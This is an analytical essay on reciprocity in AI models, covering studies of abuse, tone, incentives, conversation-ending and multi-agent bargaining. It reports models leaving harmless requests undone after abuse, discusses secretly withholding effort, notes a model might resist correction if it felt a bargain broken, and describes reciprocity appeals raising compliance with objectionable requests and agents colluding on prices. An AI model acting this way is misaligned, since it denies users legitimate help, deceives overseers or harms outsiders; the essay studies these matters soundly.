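Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight models in 448 five-turn conversations. In 384 of them, or 48 per model, the user opened with a neutral request, became frustrated, insulted the assistant, abused it personally and then continued the abuse. The task was harmless throughout and involved coding, planning, writing or a factual question. The researchers wrote two series of messages for each kind of task, in English and Chinese, and ran each version three times. In the other 64 conversations, the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the assistant.

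Three other language models labelled every reply, and the majority decided. They looked for five things:

- Hard disengagement: the assistant states without conditions that it will not continue, and offers no way to resume now or later. "I'll go on if the insults stop" does not count.
- Soft withdrawal: the assistant steps back in some other way, for instance by pausing, or by closing the exchange while offering help in a new one.
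- Availability: the assistant makes clear that help is still on offer.
- Task work: the reply contains actual code, editing, planning, explanation or facts, whether or not they are any good.
- Boundary setting: the assistant responds openly to the user's tone or treatment of it.

A reply can't be both a hard disengagement and a soft withdrawal, but a soft withdrawal can also fall into any of the last three categories. The counts in the table are out of each model's 48 replies to the fifth message.

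| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task work | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |

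Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the exchange half the time, and four models never did. Guey and colleagues shuffled the model names within matched sets of conversations 100,000 times, and no shuffle produced a spread as large as the observed one.

An assistant can also stay available without helping. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 conversations but did any task work in only 7, while GPT-5.5 did some in 38. Grok 4.5 often stepped back and did task work in the same reply, at least ten times. Knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting the response either. GPT-5.5 never ended an exchange, but GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, ended 15 and did task work in only 12.

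The researchers ran all eight models through an online service in July 2026 without adding a system prompt. Five models had dated version labels: Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (April), Claude Opus 4.8 (May) and Grok 4.5 (July). The other three labels had no date. Providers can change a model or its instructions at any time, so the figures describe the services as they were in July 2026.

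The labels for hard disengagement are the most trustworthy. They matched human coders' labels with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.64 to 0.68 for soft withdrawal. The figures for task work also need some care, because the labelling models were given only the latest message and the reply to it. An assistant that had finished the job three turns earlier could therefore score zero for task work. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually added something, but the user may not have still needed it.

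Gemini's exits were typically as brief as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and none of its 48 replies mentioned the user's tone. The word "Understood" suggests compliance rather than punishment, so Gemini may have read the abuse as a request to be left alone.

### Whether the abuse caused the withdrawal

The models produced no hard disengagements in the first three turns, 4 in the fourth and 62 in the fifth. But the abuse grew worse as the conversation grew longer, so this timing alone can't show whether the models were responding to cruelty or to an unproductive conversation.

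On the two series of tasks used in both conditions, the models ended 11 of 96 conversations with a user whose abuse escalated and 1 of 64 with a user who was constantly frustrated. This suggests the insults mattered, but Guey and colleagues rightly decline to treat the comparison as a causal control. It covers only two of the eight series, with fewer repetitions, and the users differ in more than unkindness. The frustrated user repeats a complaint, while the abusive user says something new and more personal each time.

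A proper control would keep the request, number of turns and message length the same, and vary only whether the user is angry with the assistant, a colleague or their own code. It would also include a polite user, because without one the study can show at most negative reciprocity, in the form of withdrawal.

The design also has no user who apologises, but four conversations hint at how firm these exits are. DeepSeek V4 Pro (three times) and Qwen3 Max (once) ended the exchange in the fourth turn. The researchers sent the fifth abusive message anyway, and only one of the four replies was another hard disengagement, even though the user had given the models a further reason to leave.

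The two Claude models behave somewhat like their predecessors did in repeated games, where those earlier models started by cooperating and mostly stopped after the other player defected. The resemblance is suggestive, but a game and a coding request have little in common, and no study has tested the same versions on both.

### Tone and accuracy

Many more experiments test whether politeness gets better answers. In the best-known recent one, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones, from "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered more questions correctly when the prompts were very rude (84.8%) than when they were very polite (80.8%).

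That gap is a difference of two questions out of 50. The researchers ran each version ten times and found very small p-values, but repeating the same questions mostly shows that GPT-4o answers them consistently. It can't show that the gap would appear with 50 different questions.

The effect did not replicate even on the same questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a longer paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, reran them in February 2026, and GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones, a difference of a fifth of a question. They also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and added flattery and threats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seven tones.

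| Model | Flattery | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |

Some of these effects are large, but they don't look like reciprocity, which would make a model do best for users who flatter it and worst for users who threaten to destroy it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when threatened, Flash Lite did worse after flattery than after a threat, and GPT-5 nano did as badly after flattery as after insults.

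The effects also change with the prompt. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) tested the same four models on 570 MMLU questions but told them to reason step by step before answering. GPT-5 nano's 11-point drop under threat disappeared (86.9%, against 86.4% in the neutral tone), and Flash Lite's loss after flattery shrank from about 10 points to 1.4. The opening sentences were also different, so the reasoning may not explain the whole change. Still, a stable tendency to punish threats should persist when the prompt is reworded.

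Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on a larger set of 1,446 questions in six subjects. The models scored slightly lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law, and chance alone would produce about two. The biggest difference was 3.2 percentage points. Very polite prompts didn't reliably raise scores either, and GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower in philosophy with them than with neutral prompts.

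Older models may have been more sensitive to tone. Dobariya and Kumar cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B made more mistakes after the rudest prompts, while GPT-4 scored about the same with the rudest and politest prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the link between tone and quality is not stable across model generations.

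### Why a wrong answer need not be a punishment

To punish a rude user on a multiple-choice question, a model would have to identify the right answer and choose another. None of these studies tests whether models do this, and their results could have more ordinary explanations.

Adding any sentence to a prompt changes the text the model is continuing. In several of these experiments the neutral version had no added sentence, so a remark about the weather might have changed the score as much as an insult did. A threat may also resemble an attempt to bypass a model's safety training. Dobariya and Kumar suggest this for GPT-5 nano, though they call their account of what happens inside the models conjecture.

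The survey offers an explanation closer to reciprocity, which is that models may have learned from human writing that rudeness goes with failed cooperation. If people on forums withhold help from rude strangers, a model that imitates them has learned part of the norm. But rude questions may get poor answers for other reasons, for example because they are often bad questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) began with its researchers' impression that "impolite or degraded prompts" get less useful replies. That phrase combines rudeness with poor prompt quality, and an experiment has to separate them. The same project also examines whether rudeness in one exchange affects the replies in a later one. This would be a much better test for a grudge, because the later message could be identical for every user.

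Effort might be a better measure of reciprocity than accuracy, since an assistant can do less for a rude user without getting anything wrong. Kumar and Dobariya measured the length of replies in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces. GPT-4o wrote 286 tokens on average for a very polite user and 223 for a rude one, but the rude message told the model not to "give any extra text", so the shorter reply followed instructions. GPT-4o was also more accurate in the rude condition than in any other. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 35% more for the rude user than for the neutral one, but the neutral message had asked for a single letter. Reply length can't measure goodwill while the prompts contain such instructions.

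### Promised tips and threats

Some users promise chatbots money. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took this idea from a social media post and tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with promised tips of $1 to $1,000 "for a perfect response", and with a statement that there would be no tip.

A tip that the user pays only if the answer is perfect is an incentive, not a gift, so extra effort to earn it would be instrumental at best.

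Recent experiments find that financial incentives have little effect on models' performance. In the effort experiment by Belotti and colleagues, models solved 68.1% of the tasks when told they would get nothing and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot, models forecast how other models would do on 100 questions. Their accuracy was 79.1% without fictional financial stakes and 81.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

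Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they explain their result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed process. A model can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning, and the average length of replies in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment varied a good deal with tone. Belotti and colleagues also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and counted anything longer as wrong, so extra effort could have lowered a model's score.

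Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found changes in effort. They began each prompt with one of ten short messages, across a wide range of tasks, and had another model grade the replies from five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Promises, threats and encouragement had mixed effects, while discouragement had a much more consistent effect. When told that the task was meaningless, the models wrote less and got lower grades for effort and overall performance. However, one discouraging message included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard.

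Nahum and colleagues also let the models choose between two tasks. Models became more likely to pick a task if it came with either a promise of money or a threat of punishment. Someone who repays treatment in kind would respond to these in opposite ways. The models seem to have treated both as signs that the task mattered.

The evidence on threats alone is just as mixed. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports significant improvements in 5.2% of 3,390 responses and negative effects in about a third of the conditions. Several of the improvements were longer or more formal replies, which a user may not want.

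None of these experiments tests gratitude. To test it, researchers would need to have a user do the model an unconditional favour, then compare the model's later work for that user with its work for a stranger.

### Letting an assistant leave

An assistant that writes "I will leave the conversation here" normally cannot leave and has to answer the next message. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*). The feature is for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests.

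Anthropic's main stated reason for letting Claude end conversations is the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and regards the feature as an easy precaution. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end those conversations in simulations that allowed it.

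Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to do so when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add messages to the closed conversation but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Exits should be rare under these rules. In *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a journalist at The Decoder tried to provoke one without success.

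Microsoft's Bing chatbot had earlier been able to end conversations. According to Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, it was instructed to stop responding when there was tension with the user, and an automatic filter could also close the chat. Users complained that this happened too often. Ensign and colleagues think the main purpose was to avoid controversial replies, which would mean the feature was there to protect the company, not to punish users or protect the model's welfare.

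Ensign and colleagues gave many models a way to leave a conversation. Three open models continued real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and on how the researchers offered the exit. After correcting for false exits and for the effect of continuing another model's conversation, the researchers estimate that the rate of leaving is 0.06% to 7%.

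Leaving a conversation was different from refusing a request. Prompts designed to defeat safety training made two Qwen models refuse less often but leave more often, so a model could comply with a request and still leave.

Ensign and colleagues sorted 8,319 cases in which one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, left a conversation. The causes included abusive users, users who correctly pointed out a mistake, and requests for something disgusting, such as a scene about a forgotten tuna sandwich. The model also left users who showed it sympathy, for example by telling it that it sounded tired and asking whether it ever got to rest. A model that leaves kind users as well as abusive ones is not reciprocating the way they treat it. The benchmark built from these cases contains only single messages and therefore omits abusive users, so it can't show how much more often models leave abusive users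 than others.

### Retaliation, boundary or trained policy

Retaliation is meant to leave the user worse off because of what they did, whereas a boundary is meant to protect the assistant or the conversation and ends when the user behaves better. Calling a behaviour a trained policy explains where it came from rather than its aim, and developers could train a model to do either.

Anthropic's feature that lets Claude end conversations is poorly suited to retaliation, because the user loses almost nothing and a polite person who keeps asking for dangerous material can trigger it too. Claude's use of the feature is partly a matter of policy, since Claude receives instructions about when to end a conversation. But Claude Opus 4 already tended to end harmful conversations in simulations, and the instructions Anthropic describes mostly limit that tendency.

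Claude Fable 5's replies to abuse also look most like boundary-setting. It objected to the user's behaviour in 47 of 48 conversations and kept the offer of help open in all of them. Even so, it usually left harmless requests undone, and withdrawing from an unkind partner is the mild form of negative reciprocity. But the model sacrificed nothing in the experiment by stopping, whereas a person who walks out on a rude customer loses a sale. An assistant can also object without withdrawing, since GPT-5.5 criticised the user's tone in 36 conversations and did task work in 38.

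An apology would help distinguish keeping a boundary from retaliating. If an assistant starts helping again as soon as the user apologises, it was keeping a boundary. If it continues to give that user less help than it gives a stranger, retaliation becomes a more serious possibility.

Preference training is a plausible source of these habits. The crowd workers in Cercas Curry and Rieser's study rated polite refusals and silence highest, which is roughly how several of these assistants now treat abuse. SFT examples or a developer's written rules on conduct toward users could teach the same behaviour. All eight models in the abuse study had been through every stage, so their replies can't show which one produced it. Developers may not even have intended it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on everyday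 questions that had nothing to do with distress, and it began to answer criticism with repeated apologies.

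## Whether assistants should reciprocate, and who could exploit it

Whether reciprocity is a good trait in a model depends on the job. A model might fix a user's spreadsheet, haggle with a supplier on a shopkeeper's behalf, or stand in for a survey respondent in an economist's simulation. A model that is too generous or too quick to retaliate harms different people in each case.

### Serving a user

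One argument for serving all users equally is that tone is poor evidence of unkindness. Someone typing in a second language, or on a phone in a hospital corridor, can sound curt without meaning any harm. An assistant that gave curt people worse answers would penalise them for how they sound, and could also harm others, such as the patient of a nurse who asks about a dose.

Retaliation would also achieve little. Among people, punishing a cheat can keep a group cooperating because the cheat and the onlookers remember it. A user who gets a sloppier answer may never find out it was a punishment and so learn nothing from it.

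The case for setting limits does not depend on retaliation. Anthropic lets Claude leave a conversation out of concern for the model's possible welfare, which would justify an exit even if the user learned nothing. Another concern is that users have a reason to insult an assistant if it apologises more and works harder the more they insult it. It is unknown how much users would adapt to this incentive. Guey and colleagues wrote their abusive users' messages in advance, so their experiment could not show whether a firm response makes real users more polite.

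The two positions are compatible if a limit affects whether the conversation continues and not how good the work is. An assistant can object to an insult, or warn that it will stop if the insults continue, and still fix the user's spreadsheet properly until it stops. Several of the assistants that withdrew from abuse went further and left harmless requests undone. That is harsh, but the user can see an open refusal and then apologise or go elsewhere, a choice that deliberately bad work doesn't give them.

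An assistant can reply more warmly to a user who thanks it without disadvantaging anyone else. But if it gave polite users better answers, everyone else would get worse answers than it could give. Because being polite is easy, users could also flatter the assistant to get more effort from it.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. By default, Claude should treat a user like "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted adult member of the public". Clear signs of harmful intent lower that trust and justify more caution with related tasks. This caution is meant to prevent harm, not to repay it, so it is not negative reciprocity.

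The document also rules out hidden retaliation. Anthropic considers it necessary for safety that Claude avoid "secretly withholding full effort" on tasks from those it works for. This rule forbids quietly writing worse code for a rude user, but not openly declining to continue.

The guidance on other AI systems comes closer to reciprocity. Claude should be courteous to an AI agent that it does not work for "if they maintain basic courtesy also", and it may become suspicious if the agent turns out to be adversarial. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards a person on the other side of a negotiation, without representing that person's interests, but Askell and colleagues do not make this conditional on the person being courteous.

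Askell and colleagues also describe an exchange between Anthropic and Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to accept constraints and commits to explaining its reasoning, seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions and giving Claude more autonomy as trust grows. If Claude regarded this as a bargain, negative reciprocity could be dangerous, because a model that thought its developer had broken the bargain would have a reason to resist correction. Askell and colleagues try to prevent this by asking for something close to unconditional cooperation with human oversight. Claude may disagree openly, but they want it to value safety for its own sake, even if it rejects their reasons.

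OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two instructions conflict, the one with higher authority takes precedence. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec tells models to "obey user and developer instructions" outside certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). A rude request from a user therefore has the same authority as a polite one. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do.

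Both companies present these rules as aims. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour may fall short of them, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules.

### Acting for someone else

An agent that deals with others for its owner spends the owner's money, so the owner pays for its generosity. Some models tend to offer more than half when they bargain, which would be an expensive fault in a purchasing agent.

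Suppose two agents each run deliveries for a different shop. In each round, each agent can carry the other shop's overflow parcels. When an agent helps, its own shop loses 1 and the other shop gains 3. If both help in every round, each shop has a net gain of 2 a round, or 20 over ten rounds.

An agent that never helps gains 30 over ten rounds with a partner that always helps, and the partner loses 10. A partner playing tit-for-tat helps once, gets no help in return and stops, so it loses only 1.

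Tit-for-tat does badly when something goes wrong between two willing partners. Suppose both agents play it, and the first fails to help in round three because its van breaks down. The second agent responds by withholding help in round four, while the first helps again. The first then retaliates in round five, and they continue to alternate until the game ends. In each round from round three on, one shop gains 3 and the other loses 1, so each finishes with 12 instead of 20.

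A more forgiving agent gives up some protection to avoid this. The table compares four strategies, including a generous tit-for-tat that still helps after one third of its partner's failures to help. Where results depend on chance or differ between the two shops, the figures are averages.

| Strategy | Against a partner who never helps | Against a copy of itself, no mistakes | Against a copy of itself, one mistake in round three |
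|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | −10 | 20 | 19 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | −4 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1 | 20 | 12 |
| Grim trigger | −1 | 20 | 6 |

Grim trigger, a strategy that never helps again after one failure, resembles the way GPT-4 played in Akata and colleagues' experiment. It protects a player no better than tit-for-tat and loses far more after an accidental failure.

An agent can safely forgive only up to a limit. A partner who withholds help once saves 1, but if the agent forgives with probability g, the partner can expect to lose 3(1 − g) in the next round. Except in the last round, cheating therefore leaves the partner worse off when 3(1 − g) is greater than 1, or g is below two thirds. An owner who expects many accidents and few cheats would want g close to that limit, and one who expects the opposite would want it near zero.

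Agents that communicate can also misunderstand each other. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do and then acted. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones.

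In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in this game and Llama 4 Maverick 98.4%. But the GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each, while the Llama agents announced expensive orders, placed cheap ones and earned 2.99. An agent that punished every broken promise would have punished the Llama agents for behaving better than they had announced. A reciprocating agent therefore does better to respond to its partner's actions than to whether those actions matched the partner's announcements.

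In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as talk without consequences. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though the agents saw every outcome and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before deploying it, which seems sensible because the same model's honesty varied so much between games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never broke an announcement in one game and broke 61.9% of them in another.

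### How people respond to generous and fair machines

How an agent plays also changes how people treat it. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other, a gap called the machine penalty. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 students in China that tested whether the machine's character affects this gap.

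The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. If both players cooperated, each got 70 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. In some groups the partners were other students. In the rest, GPT-4 played one of three characters. The cooperative character cared about its partner's payoff and tried to help, the selfish one cared only about its own payoff, and the fair one cared about both but put its own interests first.

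When students knew that their partner was a machine, they cooperated with the fair character about as often as other students cooperated with each other. They cooperated less with the cooperative character (Cohen's d = 0.52 compared with play between humans) and least with the selfish one (d = 0.97). All three characters almost always declared that they would cooperate. The cooperative character kept its promises, the fair one occasionally broke them, and the selfish one often did.

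Students rated the cooperative character as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, but less intelligent. Some students expected people to return its cooperation, while others expected people to take advantage of it. Defecting against it gained a student only 10 points and deprived it of 60, but a machine has no use for points, so students may have felt they were hurting nobody.

Wang and colleagues interpret the fair character's behaviour as strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate combined with a readiness to defect against those who do not. The design cannot show this, because the model met each student only once and both chose at the same time, so it had messages to respond to but no earlier act to repay. Human coders who read its reasoning attributed its broken promises mainly to a dislike of unequal outcomes and a fear of losing out. The students, however, saw the result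 of every round, and those facing the cooperative character could learn over ten rounds that such partners never defect. The experiment is good evidence that people exploit a machine that always cooperates, but weaker evidence that reciprocity would prevent this.

The evidence is even weaker as a case for building machines that sometimes break their word. People cooperated more where promises were occasionally broken than where they never were, but this is a correlation, and the characters also differed in other ways. For example, the fair character reached an agreement to cooperate with 87.5% of its partners, more than either of the other two.

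In most real uses of an agent, somebody loses when others exploit it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation. In its main experiment, which had 2,905 participants, ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of a real person, who received the resulting money. The table shows how the other player behaved.

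| The other player's behaviour | When the person decided | When ChatGPT decided for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Trusted the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Joined a project that pays only if both join | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer in an ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Average amount returned in the trust game | 2.55 | 2.35 |

People cooperated less with ChatGPT even though a human would bear the loss. Dvorak and colleagues attribute much of the drop to participants expecting less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person. The study's index of reciprocity fell from 0.63 to 0.62, a change that was not statistically significant.

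The last row of the table nevertheless bears on reciprocity. In both columns someone had trusted the receiver, and the same person stood to gain from the repayment, but receivers returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the choice to trust them. People seem to feel slightly less gratitude for a kind act when a machine performs it. However, participants also reported caring less about equality in that case, which could explain the difference without any change in gratitude.

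Adjusting ChatGPT to its owner's answers to seven personality questions did not restore the lost cooperation. However, when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person. Owners therefore have a reason to hide their agents, and they delegated slightly more often when they could do so secretly (41% of decisions against 38%). A better solution would be an agent that openly identifies itself and earns cooperation by its conduct. The fair character in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this is possible, but that character had no owner, so the result may not carry over to an agent handling someone's money.

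### What people expect of a delegated model

If agents are to punish unfair partners for their owners, other people have to regard this as legitimate. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate various decisions would be if made by a person, or by a language model on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings describe what they believed others would approve of, which may differ from their own opinions.

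The British participants rated the appropriateness of every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game, on a scale from −1 to 1. They rated an equal split highest, whether a person or a model had made it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits lower when a model had made them, including the equal split, which fell by about 0.2. Participants therefore seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all, and a model cannot remove that objection by dividing the money more fairly.

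The American participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Across all offers, they rated rejection by a model on a person's behalf about as appropriate as rejection by the person. Niszczota and Antoniou had expected people to object to machines enforcing fairness norms, but concluded that they do not. This conclusion is reasonable, though the experiment does not prove that people judge the two cases equally. For an offer of nothing, participants rated a model's rejection about 0.1 lower than a person's, a difference that is no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

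Participants also found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than from a person, but the difference was clear only for offers above half. There was no reliable difference for low offers, where a rejection would punish unfairness, so people do not seem to think that a model deserves more punishment than a person for an unfair offer.

Bystanders' approval does not settle what an agent should do, because the owner loses money whenever the agent rejects an offer. Some owners would give up £2 on principle, and others would rather have the money. An agent could ask its owner in advance for the lowest offer they would accept. That threshold would also be more predictable than the model's own, which varies greatly between models.

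If many AI agents refused low offers, even people who never use one could benefit. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models a bargaining game in a mixed population. In the model, adding AI agents that receive offers spread fairness more than adding AI agents that make them. One likely reason is that receivers that turn down low offers make stinginess unprofitable, whereas fair proposers don't stop others from being stingy. A population in which success strongly drives imitation needed a large number of AI receivers, but mixing AI receivers and AI proposers reduced the total number of agents needed.

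Models can also influence reciprocity among people without rewarding or punishing anyone themselves. Many people help those who have a reputation for helping others, which economists call indirect reciprocity. An assistant that advises a user on whether a colleague deserves a favour helps to decide such reputations. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, had 21 language models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions in social dilemmas, then used an evolutionary model to study cooperation in populations that adopt the language models' standards. An assistant's view of who has behaved well may therefore affect cooperation beyond a single conversation.

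### Exploiting a model that returns favours

Anyone can exploit an agent that always helps. Exploiting a reciprocator is slightly harder because it requires doing a favour first, but the favour can be small, unwanted or fake. Employers face the same problem with human staff. A purchasing manager who repays a supplier's gift with a contract is showing positive reciprocity, but most firms would call it corruption because the contract was the firm's to award.

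An assistant is in a similar position when a user does it a favour and then makes a request that it ought to refuse. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that appeals to reciprocity raised compliance with such requests from 24% to 31%, among the smallest of the seven effects measured.

Even a small effect is undesirable here, because a favour to the assistant does not make a harmful request safer. Developers can let kindness affect how warmly the assistant replies but not what it agrees to do. The same separation would protect an agent's owner. The agent could thank a supplier for a gift and still judge the supplier's bid on price and quality.

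Negative reciprocity can also be exploited. If two delivery agents both play tit-for-tat, a rival can disrupt their cooperation just by making one believe that the other failed to help in round three. From round four onwards, the agents take turns withholding help, and the deceived agent's shop finishes with 15 and the other with 11, instead of 20 each. A false accusation would do more damage if the agents played grim trigger, and less if they played generous tit-for-tat. Agents that can check what happened, or ask for an explanation before retaliating, would be harder to set against each other, though explanations can also be false, as the fishing agent's were in *Social Priors*.

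### Cooperation between similar models

Two agents may also cooperate because they resemble each other, even if neither has done the other a favour. If the two delivery agents run on the same model and receive the same information, reasoning that leads one to help will probably lead the other to help too. Let b be the probability that a change in one agent's choice comes with the same change in the other's. An agent gives up 1 by helping and gains an expected 3b, so helping is worthwhile when b is above one third.

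This argument fails under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, but holds under evidential decision theory, because the choice is evidence of what a similar agent will do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal version in which b can take any value from 0 to 1. When b is 0, selfish players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the standard result, and when b is 1, exact copies choose whatever is best for both.

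They then tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave a score for how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in up to 70% of runs when the score was 80%, but never when it was higher. With ten runs at each level, the exact percentages are rough, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance.

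The models' written reasoning points mostly to self-interest, although the title suggests loyalty among machines. All of them said their own payoff was an important consideration, and they showed little concern for the total payoff. As the score rose, more of them argued that a similar player would reach the same decision. This is not reciprocity, because the partner has not yet done anything. But it can look the same from outside, so a test of reciprocity that pits copies of a model against each other could detect it by mistake.

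Agents have an incentive to fake a signal that makes others cooperate. The models behaved much the same whatever the similarity score was based on, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned a score but gave no value. An agent that wanted free deliveries might therefore only have to claim that it closely resembles its partner. Letting the models judge similarity for themselves would not obviously help, since they tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning.

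Genuine similarity can also cause trouble, because cooperation in a market, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, may harm outsiders such as customers. If two shops' pricing agents each expect the other to reason the same way, both could keep prices high without communicating. Neither shop would complain, so the usual test of whether an agent serves its owner would not reveal the problem. Askell and colleagues forbid Claude to collude with other AIs, including its own copies, in unsafe behaviour. It is doubtful that this rule covers high prices, and two agents that never communicate may be hard to describe as colluding.

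### Standing in for people in research

When a model takes a person's place in a study, it should reciprocate exactly as much as people do. Suppose a firm asks a model to play its workers so that it can predict the effect of a wage cut. Patience and forgiveness make an assistant pleasant, but a model with those traits would predict that effort stays the same. The gift-exchange experiments suggest that real workers would do less, and the firm would learn this only after making the cut.

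Receivers in the trust game differ so widely that a model that always sent back the average share would match the published mean but misrepresent nearly every individual receiver. This matters whenever a result depends on the extremes, as in a group where a few determined punishers keep everyone else cooperating.

Whether a model's decisions look human is a poor test of how accurately it reproduces human behaviour. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 raters sets of decisions made by people and by ChatGPT, and the raters could tell the two apart only when the decisions came with written justifications. A single plausible decision is consistent with many patterns of behaviour, including never responding to unkindness.

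The choice of model can also decide the result. A researcher who simulated bargaining with GPT-5 mini would conclude that people offer almost nothing, and one who used Mistral 7B would conclude that they give most of the money away. Base models generally predict people's choices in long games better than tuned models do, so the assistant that is easiest to use may be the wrong tool. Researchers can reduce the risk by first comparing a model with human results from a similar game, reporting kind and unkind partners separately, and using the model only where it reproduces the difference between them.
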